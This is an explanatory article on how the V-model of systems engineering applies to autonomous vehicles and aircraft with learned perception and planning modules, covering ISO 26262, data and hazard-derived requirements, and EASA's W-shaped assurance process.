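# The V-model for autonomous vehicles and robots with learned perception and planning

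## What are the V-model and an autonomy stack?

The V-model is a process for developing technical systems that pairs each level of specification with a matching level of testing. Engineers draw it as the letter V. The left arm covers writing requirements and dividing the system into smaller parts. Engineers build those parts at the bottom of the V, then combine them in stages up the right arm, testing at each stage. The process comes from software and systems engineering and is common wherever a fault can injure someone.

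Autonomous vehicles and robots sense their surroundings and move without a person steering. Their software is usually an autonomy stack, a chain of modules that turns sensor data into motion. Some of these modules are learned, meaning their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote by hand, as in older software.

### The steps of the V

A driverless shuttle bus serves as an example here, with invented figures. Work starts at the top left of the V with requirements, which come in two layers. The upper layer contains the needs of the people concerned, such as a town that wants a shuttle between its station and its hospital that does not endanger anyone on the street. In the lower layer, these needs become statements that a tester can check, such as "the shuttle stops for any pedestrian in its path, by day, on dry or wet streets, at speeds up to 30 km/h."

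The second half of that requirement is part of the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which the system is meant to work. For a delivery drone, the ODD would include limits on wind and altitude.

In system design, engineers divide the machine into modules and give each module a share of the requirement. Part of this is arithmetic. A vehicle that travels at speed *v*, starts to brake after a delay *t* and then slows at a constant rate *a* needs this distance to stop:

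*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), with a delay of half a second and braking at 3 m/s², the stopping distance is about 16 metres. The engineers add a margin and require the perception software to report every pedestrian within 20 metres. They also divide the half-second among the modules. On ice, where braking might be limited to 1 m/s², the stopping distance is 39 metres, so the 20-metre requirement is enough only inside the ODD.

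Module design specifies each part in detail. For the pedestrian detector, this includes its inputs, its outputs and their units, and how many milliseconds it may take to process an image. Programmers then write the code.

The climb up the right side of the V begins with unit tests, in which testers run one module alone. They might feed the detector images of pedestrians at known distances up to 20 metres and count the misses. In integration tests, they join modules and check the data that passes between them. If the detector measures distance from the front bumper and the planner measures it from the rear axle, the shuttle will stop in the wrong place even if each module works correctly alone. System tests put the whole shuttle on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian. Acceptance tests come last and check whether the shuttle is fit for release on the actual route.

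Although testing happens late in the V-model, ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of an international board that certifies software testers, recommends starting work on the tests for each level during the matching development phase. Writing tests early also helps check the specification, because a requirement that a tester cannot work out how to test is probably vague. In sequential projects, passing one level is often a condition for starting the next. Teams that work in short cycles may run all the levels in every cycle, in which case the V shows how specifications and tests correspond but little about when the work happens.

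Traceability is the record of that correspondence. Each requirement is linked to the parts of the design that carry it out and to the tests that check it, and an engineer can follow the links in both directions. Suppose the town asks for 40 km/h. The stopping distance rises to 26 metres, so the 20-metre detection range is now too short. An engineer can follow the links from the changed speed to the detector's specification, and then to every test that used the old figure. The links also expose gaps, such as a requirement that no test covers. An earlier edition of ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2019) lists missing two-way traceability among the things that make it hard to judge what a change will affect.

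### Verification and validation

Verifying a product means checking it against its specification, while validating it means checking that it is the product people need. Software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" Lecture slides from UC Irvine give these questions alongside the formal definitions he published in 1984.

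The formal definitions are narrower than the questions. They define validation as evaluating the finished software against its requirements, so a shuttle that meets a bad requirement would count as valid. *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Shetiya, Vyas and Renukuntla, 2024) gives a wider definition, taken from an engineering textbook, that refers to the product's "original intent". The wider definition is more useful for vehicles, because a shuttle can pass every check against its specification and still hit a child on a scooter if nobody wrote a requirement about children on scooters.

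Sources differ on where validation belongs on the V. Shetiya and colleagues place it on the topmost link, between requirements and acceptance tests, and treat the links below as verification. ISTQB lists both verification and validation among the aims of system testing and of acceptance testing. The German software engineer Ralf Kneuper raises a more serious problem in *Die geschichtliche Entwicklung des V-Modells* (2018), which is that V-shaped models mostly leave out validation of the requirements themselves. An error in the requirements can then go unnoticed until the machine operates in the real world, because every later test is based on the faulty requirement.

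### Origin, and the role of the V in ISO 26262

The pairing of tests with design stages predates the V-shaped diagram. Kneuper finds it in a process that Herbert Benington presented in 1956, and credits Boehm with the first V-shaped drawing, in 1979. O'Reilly's *The V-Model* gives a less precise account, in which the model probably emerged in the 1960s from several independent sources, though no public citation from that decade seems to survive. The V-model is also the name of a German government standard. A prototype for military software appeared in 1989, and the standard became binding for the armed forces in 1991 and for the federal administration in 1992. Its current form, V-Modell XT, allows so much tailoring that some projects using it hardly follow a V.

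Business software has largely moved to agile methods, with teams building and releasing in short cycles, but makers of safety-critical machines have kept the V-model. Kneuper attributes this to the model's emphasis on checking and to how it handles products that mix hardware and software. At the upper levels, engineers work on the whole machine. They derive the software's requirements from that work on the way down the V, then integrate the finished software into the machine on the way up.

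The ISO 26262 standard, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), uses the V as its reference process model for all phases of product development. Functional safety concerns the risk that arises when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. The part on software goes down the V through software safety requirements, architectural design, and unit design and coding, then up through unit verification, integration and verification, and testing of the embedded software. The Automotive Safety Integrity Level, a risk grade from A to D, determines how rigorously a manufacturer must work. For each grade, tables mark individual methods as highly recommended, recommended or neither. The standard also accepts agile methods, provided that manufacturers don't use them to justify omitting safety measures or basic documentation.

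The standard covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and explicitly excludes nominal performance, or how well a system does its job when nothing in it has failed. A brake controller that freezes is clearly in scope. A detector that runs as built but misses a pedestrian against low sun is much harder to place there, because nothing has failed.

### One camera frame through the stack

*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to trace crashes to their causes, describes a modular stack as a sequence of four modules: perception, prediction, planning and control. It assumes that the vehicle's position is known, though in practice a localisation module supplies it. In Autoware, an open-source driving stack, the perception component receives the vehicle's position, a map, camera images, radar data and point clouds from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser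 light.

Suppose a frame from the shuttle's camera shows a pedestrian 22 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right of the centre of the shuttle's path, walking towards the road at 1.4 m/s. The shuttle is moving at 8.3 m/s.

**Perception** turns the frame into a list of objects. A detector draws a box around the pedestrian and assigns a class. A single frame contains no velocity, so a second step compares frames. In Autoware's *Reference implementation*, a tracker matches detections over time, gives each object an identity number and estimates its speed. Each entry in the final list gives an object's class, position, size and velocity. Here, one entry records a pedestrian 22 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right, moving left at 1.4 m/s.

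**Prediction** adds one or more trajectories to each object's entry, each a series of predicted positions up to some time horizon. An early draft of Autoware's message format allowed up to ten predicted paths per object, each with up to 100 positions and a confidence value. The pedestrian might get two paths, one that crosses the road and one that ends at the kerb. If the pedestrian follows the first, the shuttle at constant speed would reach the crossing point after 2.6 seconds. The pedestrian would then be 0.7 metres past the centre of the shuttle's path, still in front of the vehicle, which is two metres wide.

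**Planning** computes the shuttle's own path from the object list and the predicted paths. This path is also a series of waypoints, and it must take the shuttle towards its destination as well as avoid collisions. Here, the plan brings the shuttle to a halt. The shuttle needs 16 metres to stop and has 22, so it stops about 6 metres short. Predictions are just as important in ordinary traffic. In a design document from TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops Autoware, the planner uses the predicted paths of vehicles in the next lane to choose when and where to change lanes.

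**Control** converts the planned path into steering, throttle and brake commands. It runs at a high rate and continually corrects deviations from that path. The vehicle moves, and the next frame captures the changed scene.

Only numbers and labels pass between these modules, so the receiving module has to use the same conventions as the sender. If the detector had labelled the pedestrian as a post, the prediction module would probably have predicted that the object would stay still, and nothing would have prompted the planner to brake. Mismatched units can cause similar errors. The changelog for *autoware_perception_msgs* on ROS Index, a catalogue of robot software, has an entry later than October 2025 that adds notes on units and permitted ranges to several message fields: metres per second for velocity, radians for steering angle, and 0 to 1 for the probability of a class. Before then,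 developers had to find this information elsewhere.

Perception is now usually a learned module that uses neural networks to detect and classify objects. Prediction is now usually learned too, and in 2024 Shetiya and colleagues called data-driven methods the most promising ones for it. For planning, the same paper describes heuristic and optimisation methods in wide use alongside learned ones. Autoware now includes a diffusion planner, a generative network that takes in tracked objects before the prediction step has processed them. Control mostly remains hand-written. Some developers replace this chain of modules with an end-to-end model, a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Wang and colleagues give Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, as an example.

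The V-model fits learned modules poorly at its lowest level, because training produces no written module design for a tester to check the module against.

### What each test level is for

Developers need to test both the individual modules and the finished vehicle. Wang and colleagues studied how module errors affected the vehicle in Pylot, a research stack that they ran in a driving simulator. Most module errors did no harm. With the threshold for a prediction error set at 0.1 metres, about 1% of errors led to a system failure such as a collision; with the threshold at 1 metre, 45% did. A module's error count is therefore a poor guide to the vehicle's safety unless developers know which errors matter.

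Testing only the whole vehicle often doesn't show a developer what to repair. The same researchers spent six hours running each of two existing tools that search for dangerous scenarios. The first tool found 98 failures, of which 47 did not meet the researchers' definition of a failure caused by one module alone. The second found 265, of which 190 did not meet it. These results come from one stack in one simulator, and the definition is strict because it requires every other module to be free of error throughout the scenario.

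Integration tests come between unit tests and system tests. ISTQB advises testers who are joining two modules to concentrate on the communication between them and leave each module's own function to the unit tests. In course slides, Anderson, Pezzè and Young warn that integration testing can never make up for poor unit testing. They say that a fault between two correctly built modules comes from how the designers divided the system or specified the interface. Their example is a Mars mission whose software mixed units of measurement.

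Unlike the other test levels, acceptance testing often does not aim to find defects. ISTQB notes in its syllabus that finding many defects at this stage can count as a major project risk, and that the intended users should ideally perform the tests. That advice fits office software better than a driverless shuttle, where many of the people at risk are pedestrians who never chose to use it. For such machines, regulatory acceptance testing, which checks compliance with laws and safety rules, matters more.

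The table applies ISTQB's general lists of test objects, reference documents and typical defects to vehicles and robots.

| Test level | Object tested | Specification it is compared with | Faults it is meant to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One module alone, such as a pedestrian detector or a planner | Module design | Wrong logic or calculation; missed, misplaced or misclassified objects; an unsafe path from correct inputs |
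| Integration | Two or more joined modules and the interfaces between them | System design and interface specifications | Mismatched units, coordinates or timing; missing data; false assumptions about what a value means |
| System | The whole vehicle or robot, hardware and software together | System requirements, including the ODD | Failure to complete a whole task; unexpected behaviour of the whole machine; failure in conditions inside the ODD |
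| Acceptance | The finished machine with its operating procedures | Needs of users and the public, contracts, laws and safety rules | Unfitness for the intended use; breach of a legal or contractual duty; needs that the requirements left out |

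## What takes the place of a specification when a module is trained?

A unit test compares a module with its written design. The design of a brake controller might give the right brake pressure for every speed and distance, so a tester can work out the correct answer for any input. A learned pedestrian detector has no such design, because nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. In supervised learning, the usual method, people mark the pedestrians in a large set of images, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network until its output resembles those marks.

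Nobody has managed to write a complete definition of a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) gives two partial rules. The first is that an upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is very probably a pedestrian, but this leaves out a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is behind a parked van. The second is that an object at least eight feet tall is very probably not a pedestrian, but most shorter objects aren't pedestrians either. The rules also rely on words that need their own definitions. To apply the first rule, for example, a program would have to recognise a leg.

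### Training data as requirements

Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner analysed this difficulty in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016). They identified five areas in which autonomous vehicles are hard to test under the V-model:

- No driver can take over. ISO 26262 gives a manufacturer credit for a driver's ability to control the car after a fault, and a driverless vehicle gets no such credit.
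- The requirements are complex. Weather, roads and the behaviour of other people combine in too many ways to list.
- Some algorithms are non-deterministic. A planner that samples paths at random can pass a test and then fail the same test on the next run.
- Some algorithms learn inductively, which means that they generalise from examples.
- The vehicle must keep operating after a failure. It can't simply switch off in the middle of a motorway.

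Inductive learning most directly undermines the left side of the V. Koopman and Wagner argued that the training set in effect acts as the requirements, because the examples are the fullest statement of what the developers want. The examples are a poor substitute because they describe only particular scenes, whereas a requirement such as "Stop for any pedestrian in the path" also covers pedestrians nobody has photographed. Salay and Czarnecki make the same objection and add that training can't double as verification, because it already fits the model to the training examples as closely as the model and the learning algorithm allow.

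A team could write requirements for collecting the data, but in Koopman and Wagner's view this moves the problem into those requirements. If the team requires images of "all kinds of pedestrian in all weathers", somebody has to list the kinds. If the list omits wheelchair users, the data set still meets its requirement, and the detector can pass every test on images chosen from the same list. Kneuper's warning about faulty requirements applies here too.

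Some of the definition is written down in the instructions for annotators, the people who label the images. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, interviewed 20 specialists in driving data and perception from companies and research institutes. Companies keep these instructions under version control, much like program code, but the interviewees described gaps, such as doubt over whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. One data scientist said that guidelines can't be concise and also cover every detail. Teams often revise the instructions when annotators meet an unforeseen case, so images labeled early in a project may follow a different definition from those labeled later.

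The same labels usually serve as the ground truth, the reference description of a scene that testers compare with a module's output. If annotators leave construction workers unmarked in both the training and the test images, a detector that ignores construction workers will score well.

### Which parts of ISO 26262 still apply

Salay and Czarnecki went through every software requirement in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 and judged whether it made sense for a learned module. They assumed supervised learning and a conventional design in which only individual modules are learned. The table summarizes their judgments.

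| What the standard regulates | Does it still apply to a learned module? |
|---|---|
| Specification of software safety requirements | Partly, because a complete specification isn't possible |
| Checks on those requirements | Yes, with an added check that they cover the range of inputs |
| Fault tolerance in the software architecture | Yes |
| Coding guidelines and design principles, such as limits on pointers | Mostly not, because they concern hand-written code |
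| Unit testing | Mostly, with some methods adapted |
| Structural coverage, or how much of the code the tests have run | Not directly, though similar measures exist for neural networks |
| Match between the test environment and the real one | Yes, and it matters more than for ordinary code |
| Inspection and analysis of the finished unit | Only as far as people can interpret the model |

They also proposed 12 new requirements. The first would make a team show that it needs machine learning, and write an ordinary program if it can specify the task completely. Others cover data collection, model choice and the training procedure. Another would require testers to find out why a test passed, since a detector can give the right answer for the wrong reason.

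To estimate the effect of a missing specification, Salay and Czarnecki counted the verification and testing methods in the standard that remain usable without one, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If the specification is missing but people can read the implementation, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain. If the specification exists but nobody can interpret the implementation, 26% of the verification methods and 97% of the testing methods remain. Testing therefore depends much more on having a specification than on having a readable implementation. A neural-network detector usually has both problems, and Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination. The scores also don't measure how many faults each method would catch, so losing half the methods doesn't necessarily mean losing half the protection.

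The standard is also strict about known errors. Engineers accept a very low rate of random hardware failures because they can't eliminate them. But developers can remove any software error they find, so every failed test needs careful assessment. Salay and Czarnecki apply this rule to learned modules too, although a learned detector typically fails on some test images. They also expect a maximum acceptable error rate to be set for the module, based on its safety requirements and the risk grade of those requirements.

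They ask teams to replace the full specification with requirements on the data set and the strongest partial specification they can write. A partial specification is a rule that every pair of input and output must satisfy but that doesn't determine the output. For example, adding snow to an image shouldn't change a pedestrian's classification. Rules can also cover a sequence of frames. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), which presents a formal logic for such rules, cites the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system failed to classify her consistently. A tester can check consistency without defining a pedestrian. These rules can expose a bad detector, but satisfying them doesn't show that a detector is good. A detector that never reports any pedestrian satisfies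 both the snow rule and the consistency rule.

Some machines can meet a stricter requirement that doesn't depend on defining a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki point out that engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and meet it with lidar, radar and ordinary signal processing. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so this may be enough for a slow warehouse robot that stops for anything in front of it. A road vehicle usually needs more, because its prediction module has to identify which obstacles might step into the road.

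### Requirements on the data

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) calls for requirements on the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives a full public example, with 20 data requirements for a pedestrian emergency braking system that researchers built and tested only in a simulator. For relevance, images must show the road from the position of the car's own camera. For completeness, they must include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and at every speed from standing still to 15 km/h. For accuracy, the box around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. The balance requirements cover the mix of people, including their sex and age.

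Most of these requirements are easy to check, which is an advantage over an unwritten definition. They also connect the data to the ODD. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) describes how a team can turn the ODD into a list of attributes, such as time of day or rain, and sample data along each one. The SMIRK researchers made 616 combinations of pedestrian speed, direction and starting position and ran each combination with each of eight human figures, for 4,928 scenarios in all.

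The eight figures show that a data set can meet a completeness requirement and still have gaps. The researchers took the list of people in the ODD from the simulator's catalogue, in which every child is a boy and every road worker a man, so the data set is complete with respect to that catalogue. They also used different figures in the training, test and final verification data, to make the tests harder to pass by memorising. As a result, the child and the road worker appear only in the verification data. The detector trains on three adults, even though the collection as a whole can satisfy a requirement to include every type of pedestrian. The requirements also cover only upright poses, so they leave out a person lying in the road.

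Data requirements can also conflict. The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) says that data for evaluating a system should contain operating conditions in the proportions expected in use. Salay and Czarnecki want riskier situations to be overrepresented, so that the error rate is lowest where errors do most harm. If one frame in 10,000 shows a child running out from between parked cars, a proportional set of 100,000 frames contains ten such frames. A team can meet both requirements by adding dangerous cases and weighting the results by how often each case occurs in use, but it has to know those frequencies.

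Industrial teams often lack this kind of knowledge. In *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), an interview study, participants rated variety as the most important quality of data, above correctness, but said it is hard to describe when the operating domain is unknown. Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 experts for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* and found that written requirements often stop matching what a perception system does after its developers update the model or change a sensor. Some researchers have responded by giving data its own stage in the V, as in *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025).

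Coverage requirements specify which situations the images must contain but not how well the detector must perform on them, so SMIRK has separate performance requirements. These include 93% accuracy within 80 metres and a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres. The 93% comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and an earlier research paper inspired the limit on misses. The researchers confirmed in simulation that 93% was workable for their system, which gives the number some support, but nobody calculated it from an acceptable risk of hitting someone.

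### Requirements derived from hazards

Starting from the harm and working down the V is a firmer way to get performance requirements. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) say that such a requirement should give a detection range and limits on uncertainty and timing for each driving scenario. The range and the timing come from mechanics.

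Suppose a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s starts to brake 0.5 seconds after it recognises a pedestrian and then slows at 5 m/s². It covers 5 metres during the delay and 10 metres while braking, so it needs 15 metres to stop. If a pedestrian standing in its path becomes visible at 40 metres, the vehicle has 25 metres, or 2.5 seconds, in which to recognise the pedestrian. At 10 frames a second, the detector gets 25 frames.

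The calculation supplies only part of the resulting requirement, which might read: "In at least 999,999 of every million encounters, the detector recognises a pedestrian in the vehicle's path within 25 frames of the pedestrian becoming visible."

| Part of the requirement | Origin |
|---|---|
| Recognition at least 15 metres away | Derived from speed, delay and braking |
| At most 25 frames | Derived from the 15 metres, the sightline, the speed and the frame rate |
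| A sightline of 40 metres | Chosen when the team sets the ODD, or measured on the route |
| What counts as recognition, such as one detection or three in a row | Chosen, within limits set by the tracker |
| Who counts as a pedestrian | Chosen, mostly in the labelling instructions |
| One late recognition allowed per million encounters | Chosen |

The derived part is useful because it can be recalculated when the design changes. At 15 m/s the same vehicle needs 30 metres to stop, which leaves 10 metres, enough for only six full frames. An engineer can justify the six-frame figure to anyone who accepts the assumed speed and braking performance.

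The chosen failure rate is harder to turn into a unit test, because the share of frames the detector may miss depends on how its misses cluster. If a single detection in any of the 25 frames is enough, and misses are independent, the chance of missing all 25 is the per-frame miss rate raised to the 25th power. The detector can then miss up to 57% of frames and still keep that chance below one in a million. If instead the detector sees a given pedestrian either in every frame or in none, perhaps because the pedestrian is in a wheelchair and the training images contained no wheelchair users, it may miss only 0.0001% of frames.

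*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives a derivation of this kind for a real lidar detector. In its example, a vehicle with a top speed of 40 km/h must brake for a stopped car, but may stop braking if the detector misses the car. Physics and simulation showed that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames at 10 frames a second. The vehicle's tracker keeps an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed frames, so a single miss can be counted as harmless.

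They then found that the detector missed a car directly ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. After adding a margin for sampling error and assuming that misses are independent, they calculated that at most about one approach in 10,000 would contain 14 or more misses. The crowded scenes account for nearly 90% of that figure, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because a sample of only 67 frames has a wide margin.

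Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped car at every intersection, with intersections 500 metres apart. Under those assumptions, their limit allows roughly one crash every 5,000 kilometres, which is far too many for a vehicle on public roads. The true rate could be much lower, since they counted every approach with 14 misses as a crash and surely overestimated the number of stopped cars. It could also be higher, because they treated misses as independent. They acknowledge that this is reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the detector may miss in frame after frame.

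Engineers can also derive the permitted failure rate from a target for the whole vehicle. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) starts from the rate at which human drivers have severe accidents and concludes that, for motorway driving, severe perception misses must be rarer than one in 10,000 for the vehicle to match human drivers. Someone still has to decide that matching human drivers is good enough. It is better to make that decision when setting the vehicle's target than in a detector's test plan, because regulators and the public can debate accident rates without knowing anything about frames.

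Deriving a detector's requirements from the vehicle's remains difficult in practice. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), the problems described by 19 practitioners at five companies included breaking requirements down. They also had trouble writing requirements in advance and often relied on scenarios and the ODD instead.

### Requirements based on human performance

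We can calculate from mechanics when the vehicle must recognise a pedestrian, but not which images are clear enough for a failure to count against the detector. A detector can't be expected to find a pedestrian in a completely black frame, for example. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used human eyesight to set the limit. They argued that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the machine's either.

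The researchers altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur and changes in brightness, and measured each change on a scale from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1. About 2,000 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and said whether they contained a car. For each alteration, the researchers looked for the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly, which was 0.84 for frost. The resulting requirement is that a model must be at least as accurate on images with frost up to 0.84 as it is on the originals.

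A companion requirement is that the model must give the same answer before and after the change, as long as the change is too small to alter people's answers. Testers can check this without knowing the correct answer, so they don't have to label the test images or settle disputes about the labels.

In 2022, none of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Many of the shortfalls were small. ResNet50, a widely used network, scored 99.53% on original images and 99.08% on images with added noise that people could still see through. The researchers noted that none of the models had trained on such a wide range of changes. The results apply to classifiers of that period, but a team could run the same check on a current one.

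The method has limitations that matter for vehicles. It compares a model with its own performance on clear images, so a model that recognises only one car in three passes if it still recognises one in three after the images are altered. A team would need to add a minimum accuracy. The thresholds also apply only to images like those in the experiment. The threshold for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 with a set of much smaller, blurrier pictures, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment for its own cameras and roads. The participants sorted single pictures into "car" and "not car", while a driver watches a moving scene for several seconds and must first notice the pedestrian.

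Human eyesight may also be too low a standard. Drivers hit pedestrians at night partly because they don't see them, and a vehicle with lidar could detect many of the same people. A requirement based only on what humans can see would allow the vehicle to miss those people.

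## How has the V been redrawn for machine learning?

The classical V has no step for collecting data or training a network, so aviation engineers added a second V for training. Developers of road vehicles have focused more on choosing test scenarios and on using experience from the road in further development.

### The W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software for autonomous aircraft, introduced the W-shaped process in 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) covers its steps with the example of a camera system that detects other aircraft.

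Aviation had a particular reason to change the V, because its usual measure of test coverage is uninformative for neural networks. Aircraft software engineers normally trace each piece of code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests have run. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree. A single test image can therefore score 100% coverage.

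The W keeps the top of the ordinary V. Engineers write the requirements for the aircraft system and assign some of them to the learned component. At the end, they verify the complete system by conventional methods. Below that, one V covers the trained model and another covers the same model on the aircraft's computer.

Work on the trained model starts with data management. The team collects and labels images according to the requirements, then divides them into training, validation and test sets. It uses the training set to adjust the network and the validation set to compare versions, and holds back the test set. For the traffic detector, the images might have to show gliders as well as airliners, near and far, against cloud and clear sky.

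EASA allows the conditions for the learned component to be wider than those for the whole system. For example, training a detector on images from thicker haze than the aircraft is allowed to fly in can improve its performance near the permitted limit. EASA's terms can confuse readers from the car industry. It calls the whole system's conditions the "operational domain" and reserves "ODD" for those of the learned component (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2025, *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*).

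Before training, the team decides how it will measure performance, which network designs it will try and how it will choose between them. It then trains a version, scores it on the validation set, changes something and trains again, until it settles on one model.

The team verifies the trained model by running it on the test set to estimate how well it will perform on new images. The team also studies the failures, which then go into the aircraft's safety assessment. The test set has to stay out of the training loop. If a team keeps choosing between models by their test scores, it will tend to pick one that happens to suit those images, and the score will overstate how well the model works in flight. Cima and colleagues allow a team to evaluate several models on the test set only under careful control.

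The other V begins with implementation. A model trained on powerful machines has to run on a small aircraft computer, so engineers often shrink it, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. Suppose the detector reports an aircraft whenever its score exceeds 0.500, and a distant glider scores 0.503. Rounding the weights might lower the score to 0.498, and the detector would then miss the glider even though nobody had retrained the network.

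The team therefore verifies the model again on the target hardware. It measures running time and memory use, as it would for any software, and checks whether the trained model is still as accurate after the transfer. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers have to assess this after integrating the model, because checking each software or hardware item separately isn't enough. The W ends with an independent check of whether the team used each data set correctly throughout and whether the sets match the requirements.

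The W splits the ordinary V's unit test of a learned module into two tests, one of the model as trained and one of the model as installed. This helps because a team that tests only the trained model could miss the glider. The W adds much less at the higher levels, where it relies on conventional methods to test how a detector and a planner work together.

### Can a team meet the W's objectives?

EASA's guidance turns the W into numbered objectives. One of them, LM-04, calls for quantified bounds on generalisation, meaning limits on how much worse a model might perform on data it has never seen. The simplest bound comes from the test set. If a model gets a share *ê* of *n* test images wrong, then with confidence 1 − *δ* its true error rate *e* satisfies

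*e* ≤ *ê* + √( ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n* )

With 10,000 images and 99% confidence, the added margin is 1.5 percentage points. If the team has picked the best of 100 models on those same images, it must replace 1/*δ* with 100/*δ*, and the margin grows to 2.1 points. The formula, Hoeffding's inequality, assumes that the test images are independent random samples of the conditions in flight. Successive video frames aren't independent, and the team can't randomly sample future flights.

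De Grancey, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2024) tried to satisfy EASA's requirements on a much easier problem than recognising objects in images. Their network, described in *On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components*, imitates the International Geomagnetic Reference Field, a standard mathematical model of the Earth's magnetic field. A computer can calculate the correct output for any input, so nobody has to label data or argue about which output is correct. They still ran into ambiguous definitions, prohibitive amounts of computation and very limited theoretical guarantees.

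Christensen and colleagues, who want to extend the W, accept its general process but report the criticism more bluntly: teams can verify some of the objectives only empirically, and others not at all. Relying on empirical checks is the lesser problem, since engineers also rely on tests for brakes and engines. If no one can verify an objective, an applicant and a regulator could disagree about whether the applicant has met it, with no way to settle the question.

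EASA has responded partly by commissioning research. In the two-year project reported in MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), researchers tested methods for meeting the harder objectives, using speech recognition for air traffic control, inspection of aircraft for damage, and collision avoidance for drones as test cases. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, and found no tool that could isolate even some of them, which largely confirms what the critics say about data. They rejected few of the methods and considered the results encouraging, but interpreting the output of every method took rigorous expert analysis.

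The defence is stronger for objectives that concern the model itself. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, by EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, concluded that formal methods, which use mathematical proof, can help assess a model's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended. For instance, a proof might show that no change in brightness up to a certain size makes the detector lose a particular aircraft. The project examined these uses mainly in theory and recommended no specific tools. Such a proof also cannot show that the images resemble the sky in which the aircraft will fly.

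Restricting where learned components may be used is the more convincing reply. Aviation grades components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will not accept learned components at grades A or B at first, and a component doesn't get an easier grade for being part of a larger system. Incomplete evidence matters less when the worst outcome is moderate. However, the restriction excludes some of the most ambitious uses, such as a pilotless air taxi that depends on a learned detector to avoid a fatal collision.

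The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, thinks the industry standard now being drafted around the W puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties of the model itself, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how fully the data covers the range of valid inputs. Applicants must then show that the deployed system meets those requirements.

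The FAA's point is a good one, because a well-documented process can still produce a poor detector. But evidence about the finished model depends on the test data, and judging that data requires knowing how the team collected and used it, so a regulator needs evidence about both the process and the model.

The FAA has already agreed on a way to approve one small network, which suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces a slower conventional algorithm. The FAA and the network's developer, Collins Aerospace, deliberately chose a function with grade D, since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The case shows that a learned component can fit into existing certification procedures, but it is weak evidence about perception, because choosing an altitude is far simpler than finding an aircraft in an image.

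### The state of the aviation rules

A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is writing the draft industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first edition will cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems, but only components at grade C or below. The components must be trained by supervised learning before they enter service and must not change afterwards.

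Progress on the standard has been slow. A first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. The standard will not cover reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward, until a later edition. EUROCAE plans to report by mid-2027 on what the standard would need for it. The wait for reinforcement learning affects planners more than detectors, because developers often train planners with it.

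EASA is also writing regulations. Its first proposal, dated 10 November 2025, covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them (EASA, 2026). Public comments closed in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and by September the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

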